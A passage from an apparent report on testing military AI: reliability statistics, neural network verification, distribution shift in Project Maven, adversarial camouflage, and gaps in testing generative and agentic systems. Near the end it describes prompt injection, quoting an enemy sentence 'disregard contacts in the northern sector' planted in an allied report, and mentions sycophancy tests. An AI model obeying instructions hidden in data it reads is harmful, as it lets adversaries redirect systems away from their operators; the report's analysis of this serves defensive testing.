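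In the same period, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from Bayesian statistics. Suppose an observer considers every failure rate equally plausible at the outset, and the system then runs for *t*₀ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is:

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

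When *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half. After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 without one. To have the same chance of a billion hours without a failure, a system needs a billion hours of failure-free testing.

Their data on fixing faults came partly from a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total running time on test rose almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold. They also point out that a fix may introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, and that only a long period without failure can show that it has not. This concern is greater when a model is retrained.

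The best-known version of the argument is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report on self-driving cars by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND. It applies the zero-failure formula to the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, counting each mile as one trial. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars kill no more often than that, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, running day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

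Even driving that distance without a death would only set an upper limit on the death rate. To estimate the rate to within 20 per cent, Kalra and Paddock calculated that testers would have to observe 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years. More common events need far fewer miles. Police-reported injuries occur at 77 per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without one would be enough to show a rate no worse than that.

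A fleet of 10,000 cars could cover the 275 million miles in under seven weeks. But those cars would already be in service, and the public would bear the risk the test was meant to measure. Most military systems have smaller fleets, and combat is rare, so evidence would accumulate more slowly.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international software safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, although by its own account such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Ashmore (2014), of the British defence ministry's laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers should still quantify reliability wherever they can. Because they cannot do so in every case, standards are unlikely to require it, and a project that only follows the standard may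 miss a chance to reduce risk. Quantifying the detector's recall is clearly practical, but quantifying its contribution to very rare accidents probably is not.

### Adding other evidence

The classic results hold when trials without failure are the only evidence. Strigini still defended the RAND conclusion on those terms in a December 2025 message, quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, and added that the system and the way people use it must also stay the same. Testers can show higher reliability with the same number of trials by adding other evidence, but each way of doing so depends on an assumption they have to defend.

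**Designed experiments** get more information from each trial by changing several conditions together. Suppose testers want to know how light (day or dusk), height (low or high) and vehicle (truck or carrier) affect recall. If they change one condition at a time, they might fly 100 trials in a baseline condition and 100 more for each change. Each comparison then uses only 200 of the 400 flights. If they instead fly 50 trials in each of the eight combinations, every comparison uses all 400 flights. For example, they can compare 200 flights by day with 200 at dusk. The one-at-a-time plan would need 800 flights to be as precise.

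This saving depends on dusk having a similar effect on the detection of trucks and carriers, and at both heights. If the detector fails only on carriers seen from high up at dusk, only 50 flights provide evidence of that failure. Testers also have to assume that performance changes smoothly between the conditions they chose, which is risky with a learned model.

**Bayesian methods** combine trial results with what testers already know. If every value of the detector's reliability is equally plausible beforehand, then after *n* successes and no failures the probability that its reliability exceeds *R* is 1 − *R*ⁿ⁺¹. For a 95 per cent probability that reliability exceeds 0.99, the detector needs 298 successes, one fewer than under the classical formula. If the previous version succeeded in 200 comparable trials and the testers count these in full, they need only 98 new ones. If they count each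 old trial as half a new one, they need 198.

Using old evidence for a new system assumes that the evidence still applies, which is doubtful after retraining. A developer's good record is also weaker evidence than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if all *n* products of a development method have succeeded, and there was no prior knowledge of the method, the probability that the next one succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Five successes out of five therefore give the sixth product only an 86 per cent chance of success, even if all six are the same kind of project.

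Strong belief cannot replace testing unless there are strong grounds for it. In one of their examples, an observer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but is willing to test for only a thousand has to start out more or less believing in the million hours. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, accept that expert judgement is unavoidable and look for conservative ways to use it. Caution matters because the expert could be wrong. If an expert is 99 per cent sure that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, the remaining 1 per cent is, at worst, the chance that it always fails. The chance of failure on the next use could then be slightly over 1 in 100. Almost all of that comes from the expert's doubt, so claiming a lower failure rate would make hardly any difference.

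**Validated simulation** can stretch a small number of live flights. Suppose testers fly 100 live missions, reproduce each one in simulation, and simulate 10,000 more. If the simulated copies of the 100 flights turn out easier than simulated missions in general, the live flights were probably easy too, and the testers can adjust the live result downwards:

adjusted success rate = live rate + *b* × (rate in all simulations − rate in the simulated copies)

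Here *b* is a weight that the testers estimate from the paired missions. The gain depends on the correlation between the live and simulated results of the same mission. If it is 0.8, the 100 live flights and 10,000 simulations together are as informative as about 270 live flights alone. If it is 0.3, they are only as informative as about 110.

The live flights guard against errors in the simulation itself. Without them, 10,000 simulated missions would give an estimate of recall with a margin of error well under one percentage point, but that estimate could still be five points too high if the rendered trucks are easier to spot than real ones. Running more simulations would not remove this error. Even with live flights, testers must assume that the simulated and live missions represent the same use, and that the simulation is as accurate in the scenes nobody flew as in those they checked.

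*Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis et al., 2024) argues that the Pentagon should combine evidence from tests at all levels of realism, and illustrates the idea with a system that detects enemy targets. Some of the obstacles it describes are organisational. Contractor, developmental and operational tests have different aims, levels of realism and people in charge, so results from one phase are hard to use in the next. Shared records of the exact model version and test conditions would be an easy first step.

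**Accelerated testing** runs trials faster than real life. Butler and Finelli calculated when this makes their one-in-a-billion target practical to demonstrate. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second still needs 1.14 million years of testing, but one that receives an input once a day needs 1.3 years, and one that receives an input once a month needs 16 days. They caution that systems that receive inputs less often usually do more computation per input, and that checking each answer also takes time.

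At 100 images a second, the vehicle detector can process 2,995 stored images in half a minute, but finding that many independent scenes and labelling them correctly is slow. Mechanical engineers often speed up testing in a different way, by using harsher conditions than the product will meet. This assumes that they know what stresses the product and that a product which survives high stress will also survive lower stress. Littlewood and Strigini argue that engineers normally cannot be sure of either with software. A detector that finds trucks in thick fog might still miss one in bright sunshine because of an odd shadow.

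### Proving properties of a neural network

Formal verification uses a program called a verifier to try to prove that a network's output has some property for every input in a defined region, rather than testing a sample of inputs. The Department of Defense recommends such methods as a complement to physical testing.

The usual property is local robustness. Take one image, *x*\*, that the network correctly classifies as a truck, and allow every pixel to change by up to a small amount ε. The verifier tries to prove that the score for "truck" stays at least as high as every other score:

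for every *x* with |*x* − *x*\*| ≤ ε in each pixel, score of "truck" − score of any other class ≥ 0

No number of tests could establish this, because the region contains far too many images. The verifier instead calculates lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value, layer by layer. These bounds can be too loose. Suppose two neurons output the same number, between 0 and 1, and the next neuron subtracts the second from the first. The true result is always 0, but a calculation that treats the two as unrelated gives a range from −1 to 1. Splitting the input range in half and bounding each half separately narrows that to −0.5 to 0.5. Leading verifiers use tighter bounds and split the problem repeatedly until they prove the property, find an input that breaks it (a counterexample), or run out of time.

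Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report how far this works. These are some of the networks in the competition:

| Network | Parameters | Property | Result of the leading tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Correct advice over ranges of aircraft states | All 186 cases settled: 139 proved, 47 disproved |
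| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | Output stays within bounds or moves in the right direction | All 62 cases settled: 39 proved, 23 disproved |
| Classifier of small images (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | Same class after tiny pixel changes | 129 of 200 cases settled: 100 proved, 29 disproved |

The collision-avoidance result is the most impressive. Each of those networks has only five inputs, which might describe the position and motion of two aircraft, so engineers can write a meaningful requirement and check it over a whole region of situations. Verifiers had about two minutes per case, whereas some of the original attempts took days or never finished. The 47 disproved cases are also useful, because each includes a specific input on which the network breaks the requirement.

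Camera images are harder. The organisers included a network with 138 million parameters, but some of the properties to be verified allowed only one pixel to change. Two vision transformers, a type of network common in modern image recognition, had to be cut to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, and they classified only about 60 per cent of ordinary images correctly. Another benchmark covered movements of an indoor robot's camera. The best tool settled all 100 cases, but the movements were on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree, far less than a drone moves between frames in light wind.

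The benchmark most like the vehicle detector used a reduced version of YOLO, a common object detector, on images 52 pixels square. The property it tests holds if at least one box still identifies the same object after small pixel changes. That would be useful evidence about missed vehicles but not about false detections, because a detector could satisfy the property and still flag every civilian truck in the image.

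Verifiers can also be wrong. On the 200 image-classification cases, one tool reported 190 proofs and another found 29 counterexamples, so they contradicted each other on at least 19 cases. The organisers also found that some counterexamples broke a property on one computer but not on another, because the computers rounded differently. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proved more generally that a correct proof about a network computed with exact arithmetic need not hold for the software that runs it. For the drone, engineers would have to verify the compressed model using the arithmetic of its onboard processor.

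Researchers are working on both network size and rounding. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) applies techniques for splitting large networks across processors, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses guarantees under the rounded arithmetic that computers use. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) covers the competition's seventh edition.

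Even with larger and sounder proofs, testers would still have to choose which images to verify. Suppose they draw 299 independent truck images at random from the brigade's district, and a verifier proves local robustness for all of them. By the zero-failure formula, they can claim with 95 per cent confidence that at least 99 per cent of such images are robust to pixel changes of the size verified. Each proof covers a vast number of nearly identical pictures but counts as one trial when testers estimate performance across the district.

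## Why can a system pass its tests and fail in the field?

If the vehicle detector finds all 299 trucks in tests over a desert range in summer, testers can claim 99 per cent reliability, but only for trucks, light and terrain like those on the range. Those results are almost no evidence of how it will perform if the brigade deploys to a snowy forest. The National Academies say fielded models will certainly meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in ways nobody anticipated.

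### A different place, season or sensor

Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which engineers trained or tested a model and the data it meets in use. Sometimes only the mix differs. If testers measured recall separately by day and at dusk, they can recalculate the average for a unit that works mostly at dusk. They cannot do this for a condition they never tested. Let *r* be the recall in tested conditions and *u* the share of vehicles in the field that appear in untested ones. Then:

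(1 − *u*) × *r* ≤ recall in the field ≤ (1 − *u*) × *r* + *u*

If recall in tested conditions (*r*) is 93 per cent and the share of vehicles in untested conditions (*u*) is a fifth, recall in the field could be anywhere from 74 to 94 per cent. More flights over the desert range would make the estimate of *r* more precise but would not reduce *u*.

The best-documented case is Project Maven, whose early models learned largely from drone video of the Middle East. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter and author of a 2026 book on the project, told The Wire China that when the Pentagon used the models in the Philippines, the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine, she said, the models failed on snow and on tanks, and were no use for assessing damage because they could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off. York (2024), in *NYT*, repeats Bloomberg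 figures comparing Maven with soldiers.

| Who identified the objects | Conditions | Reported score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | Tanks, various kinds of imagery | 84% | York |
| Maven | Tanks, various kinds of imagery | About 60% | York |
| Maven | Snow | 30% | York |
| Maven | Philippines | 30% or lower | The Wire China |
| Maven | Ukraine, before retraining | 10–30% | The Wire China |

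These figures all come from Bloomberg or its reporter, so they don't independently confirm one another. None comes with the number of images, the rate of false alarms or a definition of a correct answer. Air Force Times repeats the Bloomberg numbers as accuracy on objects in general, which drops in bad weather or poor visibility. The explanation is still convincing, because the scores started to recover after Maven's staff collected satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv and had the vendors retrain the models on them.

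Maven has changed a great deal since, so the 60 per cent figure is a poor guide to it today, but there seems to be no comparable public figure for the current system. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that by May 2022 an American corps was regularly using Maven to pass the locations of possible targets to Ukraine, with 267 on the busiest day. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how the United States used the current software in 2026 to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. These numbers measure speed, not how many detections were wrong or how many targets the models missed. CSIS says analysts still review the models' labels, but it gives no accuracy figure.

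The other standard example is a 2021 US Air Force experiment, which people often retell inaccurately. Major General Daniel Simpson described it in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental program first received data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. Developers then switched to a different sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time". Because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, we cannot tell which change caused the low accuracy.

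The 90 per cent was the confidence the program assigned to its answers, not a test score, so the gap between confidence and performance was about 65 points. Air Force Times places the 25 per cent in "real conditions", but Simpson was describing a test. He was right to worry more about the overconfidence than the low accuracy. A typical classifier's confidence score compares the labels it was trained on with one another, and ordinary training does not force the score down when a picture resembles nothing in the training data. An operator therefore cannot take a high score as a sign that the detector is working in familiar conditions.

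### Enemies who try to fool the model

Unlike snow, an enemy can look for the detector's weaknesses. Suppose the detector finds 95 per cent of ordinary trucks but only 10 per cent of trucks under a certain kind of netting. If 2 per cent of trucks in the test have the netting, recall is 93 per cent. If the enemy then notices that netted trucks survive and puts the netting on 80 per cent of its trucks, recall falls to 27 per cent, even though the detector has not changed and the test result was accurate.

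Attackers can also exploit weaknesses that random testing would be very unlikely to reveal. As a simplification, suppose the detector's score for "truck" is a weighted sum of *d* pixel values, with weights of typical size *w*. Random noise that moves each pixel up or down by ε pushes the score in both directions, and most of the effect cancels out. An attacker who knows the weights can move every pixel in the direction that lowers the score:

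typical change from random noise ≈ ε*w*√*d*

change from a chosen pattern ≈ ε*w**d*

For an image with a million pixel values, the chosen pattern has about 1,000 times the effect of noise of the same strength. This calculation treats the network as a simple sum, and real networks often behave roughly like one for small changes around a single image. Attacks in the field are harder because paint or netting has to work from many angles and distances, and the enemy may not have the model.

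Ordinary camouflage may be enough to defeat automatic targeting. In March 2026 Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because "they are all still camouflaged". This is one manufacturer's estimate, given without a trial count, though he had no commercial reason to make it low. He thought the technology was better suited to large offensives against targets in the open. If he is right, a success rate from one war could be badly wrong for another, even with the same drone and AI model.

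### Too few pictures of enemy equipment

Armed forces can't easily photograph Russian or Chinese missile launchers from every side, whereas a company building driverless cars can send out more cars to photograph pedestrians. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* explains that armed forces may have a lot of overhead imagery and very little from any other angle.

Scarcity affects the test as well as the training. Suppose an intelligence service has 40 independent photographs of a new launcher. If the developer trains on 30 and the testers keep the other ten, a perfect score shows only that recall is above 74 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If the testers keep all 40, a perfect score shows that recall is above about 93 per cent, but the developer has no real photographs for training.

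The National Academies consider synthetic images key where real data are insufficient or too difficult to collect, and want the Air Force to invest in software that can produce them quickly when a new threat appears. But if the same software produces both the training and test images, a detector that has learned patterns in the rendering will score very well on the test because the same patterns appear there. The scarce real photographs are usually more useful in the test set, where they can reveal whether the detector relies on those patterns.

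Testers can also estimate the loss using a vehicle they have plenty of pictures of, such as a truck. They could train one detector on real pictures of trucks and another on synthetic ones, then test both on real pictures. If recall is 92 per cent for the first and 81 per cent for the second, synthetic training lowers recall for trucks by 11 percentage points. The loss for the launcher could well be larger, since artists can walk around a truck and measure it but may have to model the launcher from a few blurred photographs.

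Training on large quantities of real data does not guarantee that a model will work in the field either. In 2023 the Maven team began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels, and the resulting model later recognised a Chinese destroyer in a demonstration for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. But Manson told The Wire China that accuracy was still "not where anyone would want it to be". One cause, which had little to do with training, is that some of the boats carrying the models have a single camera, and a drop of sea spray on the lens can interrupt tracking.

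Labelling is another bottleneck. Maven first relied on volunteers from the armed services, who labelled inconsistently and sometimes wrote expletives on the images. Bad labels also distort test scores. If 5 per cent of the labels in a test set are wrong, a perfect detector will score 95 per cent, and one that has learned the labellers' mistakes may score higher.

### Changes made during installation

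Compressing a model for the drone's processor might mean storing each parameter as one of 256 values instead of a 32-bit number. If the parameters lie between −1 and 1, the permitted values are about 0.008 apart, and rounding moves each parameter by up to 0.004. Across millions of parameters, this slightly shifts the detector's confidence scores. The detector will still find a truck in plain view that scored 0.97, but it may miss a half-hidden truck that scored 0.51 against a threshold of 0.50. The losses fall mainly on hard cases, so accuracy on a test set made up mostly of clear pictures will barely drop.

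In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that moving Maven's models onto drones "fell flat to some extent". She blames the difficulty of integrating AI with many different drones, as well as late deliveries, bureaucratic infighting and companies that preferred their own models. Computing hardware also varies dramatically across the Air Force's platforms, according to the National Academies, so a good test result on one aircraft may not carry over to the next.

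The US Navy's drone boats had this kind of trouble in 2025. During a test off California in July, one boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software fault, another boat hit it and vaulted over its deck. Some weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the sea. Manson describes what appears to be the same towing accident and says the boat had accidentally switched into autonomous mode. Reuters, which obtained videos of the collision, cites a person with direct knowledge who attributed both accidents to software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. Each supplier could have tested its own part thoroughly without finding a fault in how the parts communicate.

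### The world changes after fielding

Distribution shift that develops over time is called drift. Most current models do not learn in the field, as the National Academies' *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023) points out, so their parameters stay fixed while the season, the sensors and the enemy's equipment change. This makes it misleading to describe drift as a model getting worse with use, as people sometimes do.

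The correct label for the same image can also change over time. Suppose the armed group in the brigade's district sells its pickups to farmers and buys delivery vans. A detector that correctly flagged pickups in March would endanger farmers in June, although the pickups look the same. Adding more images will not correct this unless someone also changes the labels.

Armed forces have published little about how quickly their fielded models drift. The worst recent example of outdated information involves a target record, and it is not clear that an AI model was at fault. On 28 February 2026 an American Tomahawk missile struck an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. The building had stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall separated the two at some point between 2013 and 2016. Air Force Times reports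 that sources told CNN US Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated intelligence, and that former military officials blamed people who had supplied old data to Maven, rather than AI. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays Los Angeles Times findings about ageing databases and a missed note identifying the site as a school.

The case matters for testing even if no model helped to choose the target. Testers need correct answers to compare a system's output with, and they might reasonably take those answers from the official target database. A system that labelled the school as a military building would then have passed.

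### Failures that testing found

The Air Force program and the drone boats failed during tests, and tests are partly meant to expose such failures. Simpson's colleagues learned about the program's overconfidence before anyone relied on the program. After the boat collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with one of the software suppliers, according to Reuters. These cases are evidence that the technology was immature, but not that testing had failed. The collision does show that tests can endanger the people running them. It also happened at an event meant to show off the boats, and a programme that treats its tests as showcases has a reason to avoid difficult conditions.

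Maven's early failures are different because soldiers discovered them in use. When the Pentagon sent the first models to Somalia in 2017, special operations troops found them useless and disconnected them. Kraus writes that the models later proved more helpful, and once detected a person hiding in bushes whom human screeners had missed, but that more than half of their detections were still wrong. The deployment was in effect the operational test. That did limited harm where troops could ignore the output, but it would be much more dangerous with a weapon that attacks what it detects.

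The reported failures of the HX-2, an attack drone made by the German company Helsing, are harder to classify. According to a German defence ministry presentation described by Kyiv Post, only 25 per cent of the drones launched in frontline tests by a Ukrainian regiment. The presentation also said that Helsing's drones for Ukraine lacked the components needed for AI guidance and target acquisition. If so, the launch failures are little evidence about the AI, but the missing components show that a delivered product can differ from the one a buyer expects. According to Militarnyi's summary of a report in the German newspaper *WELT*, the drone hit its target in five of 14 attacks, and the misses were mostly due to technical problems such as unstable video rather than Russian air defences. With so few attacks, the underlying hit rate could be anywhere from about 13 to 65 per cent.

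Helsing disputes Bloomberg's reporting on the drone and says Ukraine is ordering more after successful frontline tests (Chomsky, *Helsing challenges Bloomberg claims, says Ukraine expanding HX-2 orders*). Ukrainian soldiers were testing the HX-2 near Pokrovsk in March 2026 (DW, *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line*, 2026). In November, Germany's procurement office announced that two attack drones, one from Helsing and one from its competitor Stark, had passed live-fire trials (Höller, *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year*, 2026). The better results may be due to improved drones, easier conditions or both.

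Public reports often do not separate AI faults from other faults. OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* (2025) classifies crashes of Anduril's drones as AI malfunctions, but a drone can also crash because of its engine, its radio link or its pilot. A failure can also have several causes. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* recounts how an American Patriot battery shot down an RAF Tornado that its system had identified as a missile. A British inquiry found that several factors had combined to cause the shootdown.

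### How testers respond

One response is to declare an operating envelope, the range of conditions for which a system is designed and its performance is claimed. For the vehicle detector, it might cover heights from 100 to 600 metres, daylight and dusk, and no snow. The envelope is useful only if someone notices when the drone leaves it. The drone can measure its height and the light, but it has no instrument for detecting that the armed group has changed vehicles. A narrow envelope also limits when a system can be used. One that excluded snow would have ruled out Maven for much of a Ukrainian winter, when the Americans most wanted it.

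Testers can also measure how closely their data resemble the field. They can count missing combinations of conditions, and they can train a second model to tell test images from field images. If the model does no better than chance, it has found no difference between the two sets. If it is right 95 per cent of the time, the sets differ, though perhaps only in something as trivial as a time stamp in the corner. This method needs images from the field, which testers may not have before a war. It also cannot detect that pickups now belong to farmers, because the images look the same as before.

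Adversarial test teams, often called red teams, look for failures as an enemy would, and finding even one gives the developer something to fix. Finding none is much weaker evidence. If a team tries 300 netting patterns and none defeats the detector, testers cannot use the rule of three to claim that fewer than 1 per cent of enemy patterns will work. The rule assumes that future patterns come from the same source as the tested ones, whereas an enemy will keep whichever patterns work. The enemy may also have months to watch the fielded drone, compared with the red team's week.

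Retest triggers, the changes after which a system must be tested again, work well when the change is obvious, such as a new camera. A fall in performance is harder to spot, because operators check the boxes the detector draws around vehicles but seldom learn about the vehicles it missed. Suppose 100 military vehicles use a road each month. In the first month the detector flags 90 of them and two civilian cars, so 98 per cent of its boxes are correct. Then the enemy starts using nets, and the detector flags only 40 military vehicles and two civilian cars. Its boxes are still 95 per cent correct, and to the operator it looks as if fewer military vehicles used the road. To discover such misses, someone has to watch a random sample of the video without relying on the boxes.

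The evidence also has to reach the people who retrain the model. The National Academies warn that commercial tools for this often assume a constant fast data link, which forward units will not have in a crisis. Some makers of autonomous vehicles record only the moments when the AI and the driver disagree. The drone could similarly save video whenever the operator marks a vehicle that has no box. The National Academies also caution that corrupted or poisoned data from the field can make the retrained model worse. Bateman and Manson report that Maven's vendors were retraining models overnight in 2022, which would leave very little time to test each version.

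All these methods depend on someone having thought of the relevant condition, or on data in which it already appears. Statisticians can use the Good–Turing estimate to predict how often new kinds of scene will appear. If 1,000 independent scenes from the district include 40 kinds that occur only once, then about 40 in 1,000 future scenes, or 4 per cent, will be of kinds not yet seen. But the estimate does not show what those scenes will contain or whether the detector will cope with them. It also holds only while the district stays the same, so an enemy who brings in a new vehicle can suddenly make it wrong.

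Developers can still limit the harm that an unforeseen error causes. Matviyuk told Air Force Times that at his company an operator always orders the final strike, to protect civilians. Every other Ukrainian drone company the outlet spoke to also leaves that decision to a person.

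## Do established test methods work for generative and agentic AI?

The vehicle detector only draws boxes, and testers can check each box against a correct answer. Newer military systems do much more with the same video. In Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026), Gregory Allen, an architect of the Pentagon's current AI policy, says that a model in about 2019 could report 20 people in a drone image, while a current one can also report that none of them were there the day before, list the weapons near them and recommend which artillery should fire.

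Generative models produce new text, images or code instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. The best known are large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text. An agentic system uses such a model to pursue a goal over many steps, choosing its own sources, tools and subtasks.

### A gap in the rules

The Department of Defense excludes generative AI, including agents built on language models, from Manual 5000.101 until test procedures for it mature. These systems probably still have to be tested, because the Department issued a separate manual on software testing the same day, and a language model is software. But testers have no official procedure for the features that distinguish these models from other software.

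In December 2025 the Pentagon introduced generative AI on a very large scale by launching GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial language models, starting with Google's Gemini. The Department of War's announcement, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), emphasises that every tool on the platform is certified as secure for handling sensitive unclassified information. This certification concerns data protection, and a secure chatbot can still give wrong answers. On accuracy, the announcement mentions no operational test, but says that Gemini checks its output against Google Search to ensure reliability and reduce hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements.

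*Demystifying GenAI.mil for Standards Research* (2026), a slide deck from the Pentagon's Defense Standardization Program, warns that a model is more likely to hallucinate when it relies solely on public web data. A web search may still prevent some errors, while leaving more than a search of official records would. Testers could measure the difference by asking the same questions with each source. The Pentagon added ChatGPT to GenAI.mil in August 2026 after months of security testing, according to Tucker's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026).

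Harper (2026) reports in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* that by September 2026, 1.7 million of the Department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, about half a million of them nearly every day. Graham (2026) gives a higher figure from the same month in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. With either figure, uncommon errors add up. If half a million people each asked ten questions a day, and 1 per cent of the answers contained a serious mistake, there would be 50,000 serious mistakes a day.

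Staff have also used the platform to build 100,000 agents. Testing them all at a rate of one a day would take more than 270 years. Most presumably do office work and need little testing, but someone has to identify the ones that need more.

Agent Network is closer to combat. The Department of War announced it in June 2026 in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. The Department promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding, and says the system does not autonomously select or strike targets. But a commander can only choose among the options on the screen, so testers would also need to find out which developments the agents miss or leave out. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools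 aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) notes continuing concerns about how much power such agents have and who governs them.

No public test manual for these systems seems to have followed. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on developmental testing leaves generative AI and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to future releases. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists no later guide to testing AI-enabled systems. The department's office responsible for developmental testing describes the necessary methods and tools as "still emerging" on its web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*. The department may have classified or internal procedures, so an outsider can't tell how it will keep its promise to test Agent Network.

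### Testing a chatbot

Established methods work fairly well for a language model that answers one question at a time. Testers can still choose representative tasks, vary the conditions in a designed experiment and count the failures.

Scoring is harder when there is no single correct answer to compare the output with. If a staff officer asks a model to summarise a 30-page intelligence report, many different summaries would be acceptable. Testers can list ten facts that any good summary must include, then have two analysts independently mark omissions and false statements. They also have to report how often the analysts disagree. If the analysts reach different verdicts on one summary in five, a two-point gap between two models' scores may be due more to inconsistent marking than to a difference in the quality of their summaries.

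Keeping test data independent is also harder. The detector's testers could check their images against the training data, but a language model may have been trained on much of the public internet, and its developer may not disclose the details. Old exam questions or published military manuals are poor test material because the answers may have been in the training data, so testers do better to write new questions.

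The wording of a question becomes a test condition, as light and height were for the detector. Language models tend to agree with opinions that users express, a fault known as sycophancy. To measure it, testers could give a model a set of reports and ask whether a bridge they describe is still usable, then ask again with the same reports, adding that the commander is sure it is. If the answer changes, the model is a poor check on the commander's judgement.

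Fox, in *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*, describes a Pentagon pilot in which more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts compared three language models for use in military medicine. The pilot was a red-team exercise, so it could reveal faults but not how often they would occur in ordinary use.

### What established tests assume

An agent is much harder to test because its behaviour is a sequence of steps, called a trajectory. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) give the fullest public analysis of this problem in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. They screened 26 documents, mainly from American, British and NATO organisations, and extracted 240 testing practices. They counted a practice if the document described a distinct activity in enough detail to identify what testers examine, at which stage, and against what criterion.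 They also interviewed about a dozen experts, chosen through personal contacts.

They then identified each method's assumptions about the system under test, keeping only those that the method's description stated or directly implied. This left eight assumptions, which they compared with the properties of agentic systems.

| Cluster | What established tests assume | What an agentic system does |
|---|---|---|
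| Specifiability | Behaviour falls into types that testers can sample | Devises new actions to reach its goal |
| Specifiability | Testers know the inputs in advance | Chooses which sources to query |
| Specifiability | The set of connected tools and systems is fixed | Can gain tools, data sources and subagents after certification |
| Stability | Repeated trials are independent draws from one process | Feeds each step into the next, so variation builds up |
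| Stability | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Keeps memories that alter its later behaviour |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | Adjusts its priorities as circumstances change |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Passes work between agents in ordinary language |
| Supervisability | An operator can understand the system and stop it in time | Adapts, delegates and acts too quickly for one person to follow easily |

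The detector's testers faced 4,800 combinations of conditions and could cover every pair of conditions with about 50 scenes. An agent that picks one of ten tools at each of 50 steps has 10⁵⁰ possible sequences, not counting the different instructions it could give each tool. Nobody has established that covering pairs would catch most of an agent's failures.

In one of the paper's invented scenarios, an agentic system maintains a shared picture of nearby ships and aircraft for a group of warships. It draws on surface radar, airborne surveillance, submarine sonar and allied reports, and chooses which source to query when it finds a gap. Suppose testers run 20 simulated missions in calm weather and 20 in storms to learn how storms affect the picture, and the system uses allied reports more often in the storms. If the picture gets worse, the cause could be the weather, the change of sources or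 both. Testers could force the system to use the same sources every time, but they would then be testing a different system from the one intended for use.

The allied reports also pose a risk because a language model receives both its instructions and its information as text, and can treat information as an instruction. An enemy who gets a sentence such as "disregard contacts in the northern sector" into a report might redirect the system. Checking the report's format would not catch this.

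The same scenario shows how test results can go out of date without any change to the software. Suppose that on Monday the system infers that a vessel is a fishing boat because it is moving slowly near fishing grounds, and stores that conclusion. The officer who takes over on Tuesday sees "fishing boat" with no sign that it was inferred, and the system uses the label to interpret new radar returns. The retest triggers described earlier are events such as a new camera or a new model version. No such event has occurred here, so nobody repeats the tests. Wiping the memory at each change of watch would restore the system that testers approved, but officers would lose the continuous picture they wanted from the system.

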